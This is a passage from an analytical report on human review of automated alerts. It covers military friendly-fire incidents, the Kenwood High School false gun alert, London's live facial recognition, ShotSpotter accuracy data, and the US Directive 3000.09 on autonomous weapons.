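Petrov's case is one of the best-known examples of successful human validation, though its importance is uncertain. Most of the public evidence about his reasoning comes from Petrov himself. He also had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might have rejected the warning themselves. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would require confirmation from several systems. Petrov did, however, stop one false warning from going further up a chain of command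 in which everyone had little time.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time, and Kuwait acknowledged the error. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that US Congressional Research Service data also list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

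Much of the rest is unconfirmed. Rogoway (2026), in an article for the military news site *TWZ*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles and hit all three jets. The report was based on three people familiar with early accounts. Rogoway finds this plausible because the visible damage and the survival of all six crew members suggest small air-to-air missiles rather than large ones fired from the ground. Binnie (2026) wrote in *Iran conflict 2026* that the claim was still uncorroborated in June. He also reported that Iranian pilots had appeared on state television to take credit for the confusion, though they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. They said they had just bombed an American base in Kuwait at very low altitude.

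Nobody has publicly explained why the identification equipment failed to prevent the shots. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that both types of aircraft carry it. It is unclear whether the American jets had theirs switched on, according to *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). A former pilot told the magazine that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that a missing signal would not by itself justify firing. Kuwaiti forces were tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before.

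The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes an unverified video that seems to show the Kuwaiti pilot firing from close enough to see the target. The incident happened at about 7 a.m. in Kuwait, after sunrise. If the video is genuine, poor visibility is an unlikely explanation, but the pilot's intentions would still be unknown.

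American forces have made similar mistakes to Kuwaiti forces. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that in December 2024 USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like the Vincennes, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the strait on 4 December 2026 because of what a preliminary investigation called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

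### A laser and a party balloon

In February 2026, US personnel fired an anti-drone laser near El Paso, Texas, on the Mexican border. Officials later told reporters that the target was a party balloon. The FAA and the defence department had been disputing the laser's use so close to airliners, and the FAA closed the airspace over the city. It announced a ten-day closure but lifted it within hours. Members of the government publicly gave a different reason, saying that Mexican drug cartels had flown drones across the border.

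Public accounts do not establish whether software classified the balloon as a drone or the operators misidentified it themselves, and they do not show how long the operators had to decide. Officials' accounts suggest that the shot did little harm but that the dispute over it briefly closed a city's airport.

### Sorting the errors

Only the Patriot losses clearly involved people accepting a machine's error. Automatic fire would have hit the same two aircraft, because the software had already classified both as missiles. Requiring a crew to approve every shot would not have helped much if the crew had been trained to trust the software.

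More careful human review could have saved the aircraft, but it might also have let missiles through. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier worked example, who stops 95% of false alerts and dismisses 10% of real ones, had checked the 11 Patriot engagements, of which two were false and nine were real. The break-even cost ratio would be only about 2, meaning that automatic fire would be better if a missed missile did more than about twice as much harm as the loss of one jet. A missile that hits a crowded base can easily do that, so automatic fire would often be the better choice. If the reviewer dismissed just 1% of real missiles, the ratio would rise to about 21. The Defense Science Board was therefore right to combine its call for more operator control with better displays, training and identification. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would help whether a person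 or a machine made the decision.

The Patriot crews in these incidents relied too much on their software, whereas the Vincennes crew misread or ignored correct data from theirs. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to examine how an organisation's policies affect automation bias.

Whether an autonomous Aegis would have shot down the airliner depends on the rules its operators had given it. One of the ship's automatic identification rules that day labelled aircraft as assumed enemies only if they flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots. The airliner did neither, and it did not set off the ship's automatic alerts. But a programmer could also have turned the crew's standing instructions into software that treated any aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy, warned it, and fired if it kept coming without answering. That software would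 have destroyed the airliner even if no one had misread anything.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed on this point. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crowe argued that the aircraft would still have been unidentified and assumed to be an enemy, and that the crew would probably have acted the same way. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been decisive, but Crowe doubted it. Fogarty and Crowe both suggested showing altitude on the large screen, which would have addressed the known error more directly than automatic fire, regardless of who was right.

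In the Soviet case, a person corrected the machine. A system that automatically passed every warning up the chain of command would have done worse, although not necessarily disastrously. A rule requiring confirmation from a second type of sensor could have stopped the false warning without Petrov, but it would also have delayed a genuine warning by several minutes. Petrov's advantage was that he considered whether the alert made sense as an act of war, which nobody had programmed the satellites' computers to do.

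If the reports about Kuwait are right, a pilot made the error, and there is no public evidence that AI contributed to it. The pilot apparently made the same mistake three times in quick succession, which shows that repeated errors are not unique to software. An automated veto might have helped if it had blocked the weapon from firing at any aircraft that gave a valid friendly reply and left all other firing decisions to the pilot. This would have worked only if the F-15Es' transponders were on and the Kuwaiti aircraft could read their codes. The lack of a reply should never authorise a shot, because a friendly transponder may be broken and an airliner may not carry military codes.

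The El Paso incident was mainly a failure of coordination, and quicker decisions would not have prevented it. Better software might have recognised the balloon, since a balloon drifts with the wind and has no propellers for radar to detect. But someone would still have had to agree with the FAA on when and where the laser could fire. That agreement would be more important with an autonomous laser, because there would be no pause before each shot to warn pilots.

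Coordination also failed in two of the deadlier cases. The captain of the Sides kept his correct judgement to himself, and the Patriot batteries lacked a shared picture of the sky. A well-designed network could have passed on this information faster than people did. It could also have spread the Vincennes's false F-14 label to every ship in the area. Operators would therefore need to see whether a label came from a sensor, a rule or a colleague's guess.

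### What investigated failures leave out

Correct decisions not to fire rarely lead to an inquiry. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American warship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14 without incident. The inquiry into the shootdown covers that episode in one sentence. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area in 1988. If that rate was typical, well over 50,000 had crossed since the US Navy began escorting tankers there the year before. Some passed near American ships whose crews had to decide whether they were dangerous, but the inquiry does not report how many such decisions the crews made or how many were close calls.

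People made or shared in most decisions to fire at aircraft during this period, so a long list of human errors could simply reflect how often people were involved.

Another weakness of inquiries is that investigators already know the outcome. A transponder code that the Vincennes's crew saw once now seems obvious to check, but they were also dealing with gunboats, a jammed gun and equipment falling from desks as the ship turned sharply. One officer pressed the same button more than 20 times because a colleague had not completed the step needed to make it work. To test whether other people would have done better, investigators would have to give them the same confusion and the same few minutes, without telling them the answer.

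None of the older systems, including Aegis in 1988, the Patriot and the Soviet satellites, used modern machine learning. Aegis tracked aircraft and displayed data but could not identify aircraft types. The error rates of these systems are therefore a poor guide to those of current classifiers, which may recognise an airliner or a balloon much more reliably but can also fail in unfamiliar ways. The human problems are more likely to persist. People will still have to judge a label without seeing all the evidence behind it, and may still assume that someone else has better information.

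Researchers could compare crews and software more fairly with recordings like those from the Vincennes. They could mix tracks from known failures with many ordinary flights and genuine attacks, then give the same recordings to trained crews, to software and to crews using the software. The test would include the correct decisions that inquiries leave out, but it could not reproduce the fear of being hit.

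## Police and school alerts that a person must confirm

Schools and police forces use systems designed to detect guns on school cameras, wanted people in crowds and the sound of gunfire. A person must confirm each alert before officers act on it. These checks happen every day, and some schools and forces publish figures on the outcomes, whereas inquiries into mistaken shootdowns rarely count the alerts that people correctly cancelled.

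### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of Doritos. The school's camera system flagged him as possibly armed, though he had no weapon. About 20 minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

The system, Omnilert, searches images from thousands of school cameras for objects that look like firearms. Trained safety staff then examine each alert. If they validate it, they call the police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

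- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issues the alert.
- **7:05–7:06 p.m.** The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a liaison from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

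The Baltimore Banner reports the same times, also from school officials.

The reviewers reached the right answer within about two minutes, 11 minutes before the principal reported the alert and 17 minutes before the police arrived. But Omnilert's software had sent the alert to administrators and other staff before anyone checked it. The district says they receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". The warning to staff was therefore fully autonomous, even though the police response was supposed to have a human in the loop.

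Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to the Banner's account of its report. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after hearing that the police had cleared the school grounds.

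The district and the company both said the technology had worked as intended. The superintendent said it "did what it was supposed to do" by alerting staff who could verify the threat, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. That is a reasonable defence of the software, since some false positives are acceptable when people review the alerts, but it does not excuse the way the district distributed them.

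Accounts differ on what caused the false alert. A company spokesperson attributed it to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The Inspector General found that the software had reacted to the position and movement of the student's hand. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

Investigators found no racial bias in the software, which they said considers objects, not race. Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have called the police if Allen and his teammates had been white. That question is about the principal's decision after seeing the image, which the finding about the software does not cover.

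According to the same investigation, Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Judging by the reviewers' decisions, officers would have made at least 99 unnecessary trips for every 100 alerts if every alert had gone straight to them. Those decisions do not show how many real guns the cameras missed or the reviewers wrongly dismissed.

Sending unconfirmed alerts widely can undermine even a very good review. Suppose 12 people outside the review receive each alert, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. With 1,000 cancelled alerts a year, the chance of at least one such call is about 70%. With three recipients, it would be about 26%.

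The Inspector General recommended that the district train staff twice a year and reconsider how many people receive alerts. Another recommendation was for staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Investigators could not confirm that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, because the district provided no attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

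Training may help, but a worried principal would still have to notice a second message. The district could instead withhold the alert from other staff until the reviewers decide. That would have delayed the alert at Kenwood by about two minutes, which the principal could have used to lock the doors if the gun had been real. A compromise would be to label early alerts as unconfirmed and have school police officers and dispatchers check their status with the safety office before sending anyone. The county police's own liaison had helped cancel the Kenwood alert, so the department already had the information it needed.

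That check has to happen early. The Inspector General warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Maryland is conducting a two-year study of ways to detect weapons in schools and report them rapidly to the police, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). Faster reporting would help in a real attack, but it would also leave less time to withdraw a mistaken alert.

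AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* links the Kenwood case to a reported false gun alert in November 2025 at Parkville High, another Baltimore County school. Staff moved students after the alert.

### Facial recognition on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist. Cameras photograph everyone who walks past, and software scores how closely each face resembles those on the list. A high enough score raises an alert, and officers then decide whether to stop the person. The force sets the threshold at 0.6 or higher, usually 0.64.

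The Metropolitan Police reports in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that more than three million faces passed its cameras in the previous year, and that there were 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. It also reports more than 2,100 arrests using the technology since the start of 2024.

An earlier annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, when the Met made 962 arrests after using live facial recognition cameras. The software wrongly flagged ten people in that period. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

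Critics and supporters can both find support in such figures, because there are two ways to calculate the error rate. The British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, ran a separate trial at London stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the technology, gives the count up to June 2026:

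| | Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | British Transport Police, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | Over 330,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per face | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| Correct alerts | At least 962, if each arrest followed one | 0 |
| Share of alerts that were false | About 1% at most | 100% |

The two forces had the same error rate per face, but every alert in the rail trial was false. This is the base-rate problem again. Almost nobody who walked past was on a watchlist, so a force can truthfully report a tiny error rate even if all its alerts are false.

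One alert is too few to give a precise error rate for the rail cameras, and it is unclear why they found nobody. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met made 173 arrests after more than 470,000 people passed its fixed cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). At that rate, 330,000 passers-by would have led to about 120 arrests. The rail police may have used a shorter watchlist, fewer wanted people may have passed through the stations, or the software may have missed them.

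*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial later reached a total of more than 500,000 scanned faces, at a cost of £320,000. There was still one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition.

The Met's ten false alerts are a rare, though small, sample of human validation in public. Officers stopped six people and let four pass, so their first judgement rejected only 40% of the errors, compared with 95% for the reviewer in the earlier worked example. Officers may have found these cases hard because the software picks out people who look alike. Volunteers in the face-matching experiment described earlier also struggled with pairs that software confused.

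Officers settled the other six cases by speaking to the person. Judging from context in this way, which the laboratory experiments barely tested, makes a wrongful arrest less likely, but an innocent person still has to answer to the police. None of the 12 false alerts led to an arrest, which is encouraging, but 12 is too few to show that the risk is low. Even if one false alert in five led to an arrest, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no arrests in 12.

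Police may not want to arrest a person even when the match is correct. The Met's report showed that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners*. An officer therefore has to check why someone is on the watchlist as well as whether the faces match.

### Tests and legal challenges

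Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were from Black ethnic backgrounds. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met called this a very small sample and said no demographic imbalance was statistically significant.

A small sample can still be informative, depending on who walked past the cameras. If half of the faces belonged to Black people and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.04% if a quarter did. The Met's statement is therefore hard to assess without knowing the ethnic make-up of the crowds. The watchlist matters too, because people are more likely to resemble someone on it if it contains many people from their group.

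Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. The Met says the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found the force's system accurate and balanced across ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the force uses. That result applies to the Met's software and settings, so another force cannot rely on it for a different product.

In tests, the facial recognition system used by Essex Police, a force east of London, had a higher false match rate when its watchlist was longer. The rate was about 1 in 57,000 with 1,800 images on the list and 1 in 5,700 with 18,000, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The software compares each face with every image on the list, so ten times as many images give it about ten times as many chances to make a mistake. If three million people walked past, the shorter list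 would produce about 53 false matches and the longer one about 526. A force that enlarges its watchlist could greatly increase its officers' workload without changing the software.

The system recognised 94% of the Black men and 86% of the white men on the watchlist, although the testers did not find the demographic differences statistically significant. It missed the other 6% and 14%, and reviewing alerts cannot correct these misses because they produce no alert.

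Essex paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the British data protection regulator. The ICO's audits of police forces found examples of good practice and areas for improvement.

The court that heard the legal challenge to the Met's policy ruled that it complied with human rights law and, by the Met's account, that it contained clear and effective safeguards. The ruling concerns whether police may use the technology under that policy and does not establish how accurately officers review the alerts.

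Big Brother Watch has called for the Met to stop using facial recognition until Parliament legislates, and SC Media reports that campaigners have cited a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, argues in the Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) that the police lack clear legal authority and that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. The Met nevertheless plans to install fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026.

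### When the reviewer has only a sound

ShotSpotter, made by the American company SoundThinking, uses microphones mounted around a city to detect gunfire. Software estimates where a bang came from by comparing when it reached each microphone. The company's staff then listen to the recording and decide whether to alert the police. SoundThinking advertises detection in under 60 seconds, which appears to include this review.

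Most of the alerts that pass the review do not lead officers to evidence of a shooting, although cities measure this differently:

| City | Period | What the figure counts | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Months in 2022 and 2023 | Confirmed shootings | 8–20% |
| Pittsburgh | Published in August 2025 | Alerts that led to a police report | 16% |
| New Bedford, Massachusetts | January 2021 to May 2026 | Alerts with evidence of gunfire | 22% |
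| New Orleans | June 2025 to February 2026 | Incidents that led to a police report | 24% |

The New York figures, restated in the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), are now mainly of historical interest, but later counts elsewhere are not much better. Police in New Bedford said they confirmed 24% of alerts. But in The New Bedford Light's *Only 24% of New Bedford ShotSpotter alerts confirmed as gunshots* (2026), they also say they could not confirm 620 of 791 alerts, which leaves 171, or 22%.

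The sounds that triggered false alerts in New Bedford included fireworks, a bursting bus tyre, backfiring cars and a thunderstorm. A reviewer who has only a recording may be unable to tell some of these from gunfire, however carefully they listen, because the sound doesn't contain the information they need.

According to Smart Cities Dive, SoundThinking said New York's auditors had focused on the wrong metrics. The company has also suggested that low confirmation rates reflect how police respond to its alerts. Officers can miss evidence of a shooting, since some revolvers leave no cartridge cases behind and the shooter may be gone before anyone arrives. New York's police told the New York City Comptroller (2024) that finding no evidence limited what they could count as a confirmed shooting.

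The confirmed share is therefore best treated as a minimum. If officers find evidence at a known fraction of real shootings, the system's precision is roughly:

precision = share of alerts confirmed ÷ share of real shootings where officers find evidence

If New Bedford's officers found evidence at half of real shootings, about 43% of alerts would have been real. For 90% to have been real, officers would have had to find evidence at only about one in four. A city could estimate this rate by checking how often officers find evidence at shootings that cameras recorded. Without such an estimate, neither the critics' reading nor the company's is established.

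In Pittsburgh, ShotSpotter's microphones and the company's reviewers did about as well as residents who called 911 to report gunfire, judging by police records. The City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) shows that police recorded 25% of ShotSpotter alerts as unfounded, compared with 24% of the calls. Reports followed 16% of the alerts and 14% of the calls.

The same auditors called 63% of ShotSpotter alerts "productive". That figure includes alerts marked "no report needed", which made up 45% of all alerts, so it is not a rate of confirmed gunfire.

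Speed is the clearer benefit. Pittsburgh dispatched officers about 63% faster after a ShotSpotter alert than after a 911 call. The auditors measured from the time of the report, so the comparison may leave out both the company's review and the time residents took to call. A Duke University evaluation in Fayetteville, North Carolina, also found faster dispatch and arrival, but had no data to show whether this helped victims or investigations.

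Missed shootings are harder to count. New Bedford's police say ShotSpotter detected 71% of the 241 shootings it should have picked up, so it missed about 70. But that total includes only shootings the police knew about. University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), a critical assessment of the system in Detroit, points out that nobody has estimated the true number of gunshots in the areas ShotSpotter covers.

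An alert is also more valuable when nobody else would have reported the shooting. In New Orleans, an advocacy group found 14 life-threatening scenes among 1,010 incidents, and only four of them had no matching 911 call, according to Hoodline's *ShotSpotter Flops in New Orleans* (2026). Officers spent an estimated 932 hours responding to the alerts, or about 233 hours for each of those four scenes, though they would have answered some of the other incidents anyway because a resident had called. The company's chief executive objects to judging the system by arrests, saying it "is not an arrest machine". The four scenes are a fairer test than the single arrest linked to the trial, but the city declined a long-term contract.

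A 911 call can also serve as a second, independent check. Fayetteville police collected evidence, identified victims and made arrests most often when a call accompanied the ShotSpotter alert. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* suggests that police could give lower priority to single shots that nobody reports. This would save time but delay help to victims in places where residents rarely call the police.

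Contracts can weaken human review too. New York's performance targets for ShotSpotter focused on missed incidents and did not measure whether alerts turned out to be shootings, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. The contract imposed no penalty for false positives. Under the threshold formula given earlier, a company penalized only for misses does best by forwarding every sound that could be gunfire. Concern for its reputation may restrain it, but a city that wants careful review should penalize both kinds of error.

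Cities still reach different decisions on this evidence. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its contract, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). New Bedford dropped the system from its budget but was in new talks with the company by August, according to Bianchi and Lennon's *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all* (2026). In December, Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract despite limited data on whether the technology works, according to Buchanan's *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (2026).

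### How the three reviews differ

| | School gun detection | Live facial recognition | Gunshot detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer can check | Camera images | The match, then the person in the street | A sound recording |
| Time for review | About two minutes at Kenwood | Not reported | Under a minute, as advertised |
| Who receives the alert before anyone confirms it | 15 people at Kenwood, including ten from the police | Officers and staff running the operation | The company's reviewers |
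| Who employs the reviewer | School district and police | Police | The company selling the system |

The officers in London have the best chance to correct a mistake because they can get new evidence by speaking to the person. A ShotSpotter reviewer cannot do this, although police can add evidence later. In Pittsburgh, for example, alerts go to a monitoring centre where staff can replay the recording and look at nearby cameras.

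ShotSpotter has the safest order because the company's staff listen to the recording before alerting the police. At Kenwood, three people reviewed the alert, one more than European Union law requires for some biometric matches, but someone outside the review could still act on the alert despite their agreement.

These reviews need not delay the police much. Officers took six minutes to reach Kenwood after the principal's report, three times as long as the whole review. If the threat seemed urgent, they could have set off at once while reviewers checked the images, with instructions to turn back if the reviewers cancelled the alert. But officers can be called back only if the cancellation reaches all of them, and at Kenwood it did not reach the principal in time.

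## What practitioners prefer and what the rules require

The reviewers at Kenwood needed about two minutes to cancel a false alert, but some commanders expect to have only seconds to respond to drones and missiles. They want defences that can fire without waiting for a person. Many security teams would rather let AI investigate and have people approve disruptive actions.

### The case for firing without approval

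Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, wants future systems to identify a threat and choose the interceptor or jammer by themselves. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said, according to Defense One. He expects drone swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defences. The queueing examples above support his view, since a person who must approve every shot cannot keep up with a large swarm.

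Gainey wants the system to identify threats accurately before it fires by itself, and he considers additional sensors, intelligence and people more important than autonomy alone. The strongest objection is that threats are hardest to identify accurately during the attacks he has in mind, when friendly aircraft are in the same sky. Two of the 11 targets that Patriot crews engaged in 2003 were friendly jets, although the system did very well against missiles.

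Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the directed-energy weapons maker Epirus, has a similar ambition. Hiatt expects people to start in the loop and move outside it as they learn to trust the system. He also argues that such weapons cost little per shot, cause little collateral damage and save scarce interceptors for other targets.

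If a mistaken shot really does little harm, a defender can reasonably fire on weaker evidence. But a mistake can do harm beyond the shot itself, as the airspace closure over El Paso showed. Hiatt's company also benefits if armed forces accept his argument.

Bill Edwards, who directs counter-drone operations and training at the American company ENSCO, thinks a system should earn its authority in stages. His *Disciplined Autonomy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) proposes that software should first only observe, then help people interpret what it has detected, and only later act within tight limits. He warns that operators may stop questioning a system that usually works, which makes its rare failures more dangerous. Yet he expects AI to carry out most tactical decisions by 2035, so he disagrees with Gainey and Hiatt more about how to reach that point than about the end result.

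Edwards does not say how well a system must perform to reach the next stage, but commanders could set a figure. In the earlier aircraft example, automatic fire required 91% certainty. About 32 correct identifications in a row would give 95% confidence that the system's precision met that threshold. The test cases would have to resemble a real attack, with friendly aircraft and decoys as well as drones.

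### The case for human approval

Mackiewicz (2026) argues in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that rules should require a person to verify lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. He also wants independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. His best argument is that a system that responds faster than governments can talk to each other may speed up a crisis and leave fewer chances to calm it.

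One objection to requiring approval is that a defender who cannot get it within 25 seconds will have to let the drone through. It is also hard to decide which actions are lethal. Shooting down an uncrewed drone kills nobody unless debris hits someone or the target turns out to be a crewed aircraft. A rule that covered only shots intended to kill would therefore exempt most drone defence, while one that covered any shot that could kill would apply to nearly every shot over a city, including those with the least time for approval.

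Security teams have a different reason for wanting human approval. Disconnecting a server may stop a hospital's work, and the people who run the server know more about this than anyone could learn from the logs. An AI agent can shorten the investigation without deciding whether to disconnect the server. Nath and colleagues studied practitioners' Reddit posts and found that they rarely gave language models full control. This fits the preference for approval, although practitioners who post on Reddit may not be typical.

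However, a faster investigation saves little time if the person who must approve the response is asleep or, like the Dutch volunteers described earlier, has yet to arrive. A team can avoid this delay by deciding in advance which reversible actions the software may take at night. People would still make the judgement about disruption, but once for a whole class of cases and without knowing the details of any particular attack.

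### When approval only moves the blame

Some critics object to both positions. They argue that if a machine selects the target and the operator has two seconds to press a button, the approval protects only the people who designed and bought the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

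The Patriot losses show why this criticism is persuasive. Blaming an operator for trusting the software would have ignored that crews were trained to trust it. Removing the operator would not make those responsible answer for their decisions either, and it would remove the last person who could refuse, as Petrov did.

It is better to assign responsibility according to how much control each party had. The commander who selected the firing mode, the officials who approved the weapon and the company that tested it may each have had months to consider a mistake that the operator had seconds to catch. Investigators can check whether the operator had a real choice by recording how long the decision screen was open, what it showed and how often operators in that job refuse. If nobody has refused in thousands of cases, including planted false alerts, the approval step is not working as a review.

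### What the surveys asked

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* found that 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity. The main hurdles were insufficient knowledge or skills (54%), "the need for human oversight" (41%) and uncertainty about risk (39%).

"Oversight" is broader than validation and could mean approving each containment action, watching a system that acts by itself, or auditing its decisions once a month. The respondents were also describing obstacles to using AI in cybersecurity generally, where the most common use was detecting phishing. The 41% therefore does not show how many of them oppose automatic containment. Some may want a person involved, while others may see the requirement as an unwelcome burden. The Forum recommends governance that keeps human judgement central, but warns that too many controls can create friction.

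The survey covered 804 senior executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries, according to AB magazine. These people decide what to buy and permit, so their views help explain how organisations use AI. But few of them are likely to review alerts daily, and the analysts who do might answer differently.

Even a perfect survey of analysts' preferences would be weak evidence of performance. People often don't know how many threats they miss, because nobody tells them. Participants in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues, for example, overruled a face-matching system that made no errors. Preferences also reflect blame. An analyst who disconnects a working server may have to explain it, while an intrusion that spread because approval came late can look like bad luck.

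Similarly, West Point cadets changed their answers more readily when an adviser was described as extensively tested, even though that label had no bearing on whether its advice was right. Officers' stated trust in a tested system may therefore reflect its reputation more than its accuracy.

Surveys would be more useful if they described a specific decision. For example, researchers could ask analysts whether software should suspend an employee's account for ten minutes at 3 a.m. if 90% of such alerts are real and the next analyst starts at 8 a.m. Varying the share of alerts that are real, the wait for an analyst and the kind of action would show which matters most to analysts. Researchers could then give the same analysts simulated attacks and compare the results with their stated preferences.

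### The US directive on autonomous weapons

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that Directive 3000.09 neither required a human in the loop nor banned autonomous weapons. The 2023 version keeps the same approach, though officials often describe a human in the loop as American policy. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the new version added clarifications but no major new limits on developing such weapons. The Department of Defense must design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

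The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. That flexibility makes sense, because in the models above, different arrangements also work better for a missile and a slow drone. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether a particular weapon falls short of the requirement.

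Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. Among other things, the officials must verify that:

- the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement
- the weapon accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets
- its attacks stay within the time and area that commanders intend, and it otherwise stops or asks an operator
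- tests reflect realistic conditions, including enemies who try to deceive it.

Several kinds of weapon can skip this senior review:

| Kind of weapon | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects the targets or specific groups of targets |
| Supervised defence of crewed bases, vehicles and ships | It intercepts time-critical or saturation attacks and aims at equipment, not people |
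| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | It aims at equipment, not people |
| Non-lethal weapons that use no physical projectile, such as some jammers | They act against equipment, not people |

The second row covers defences such as the Phalanx gun on a crewed ship, and is the clearest case of American rules varying with time pressure. These defences are exempt only from the extra senior review. The department must still test the weapons, train their operators and check that they are legal.

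The exemption depends much less on what else is nearby. A supervised gun on the open sea and one at a base beside a busy airport can both qualify, although a false positive is far more likely to kill bystanders near the airport. Limiting the exemption to equipment does not solve this, because the limit applies to the intended target. A system that mistakes a crewed jet for a missile, as the Patriots did, is still aiming at something it has classified as equipment. The required tests could catch this problem, but only if they include ordinary air traffic.

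Supervision also has to be possible in practice. Under the definition given earlier, the operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. An operator could plausibly do this with a gun that might fire at several harmless objects in turn, by stopping it after the first shot, but not if that shot hits an airliner. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends on the operator's reaction time and on how much harm a single mistake can do, but the directive gives no figure for either.

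Under the directive, reducing failures means bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, which rules out avoiding mistaken shots by never firing. This is the same trade-off between false positives and misses as in the error-rate models, but the directive gives no numbers.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It is hard to establish how often officials use the review or the waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss individual weapons after the 2023 revision.

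### Pressure to change the American rules

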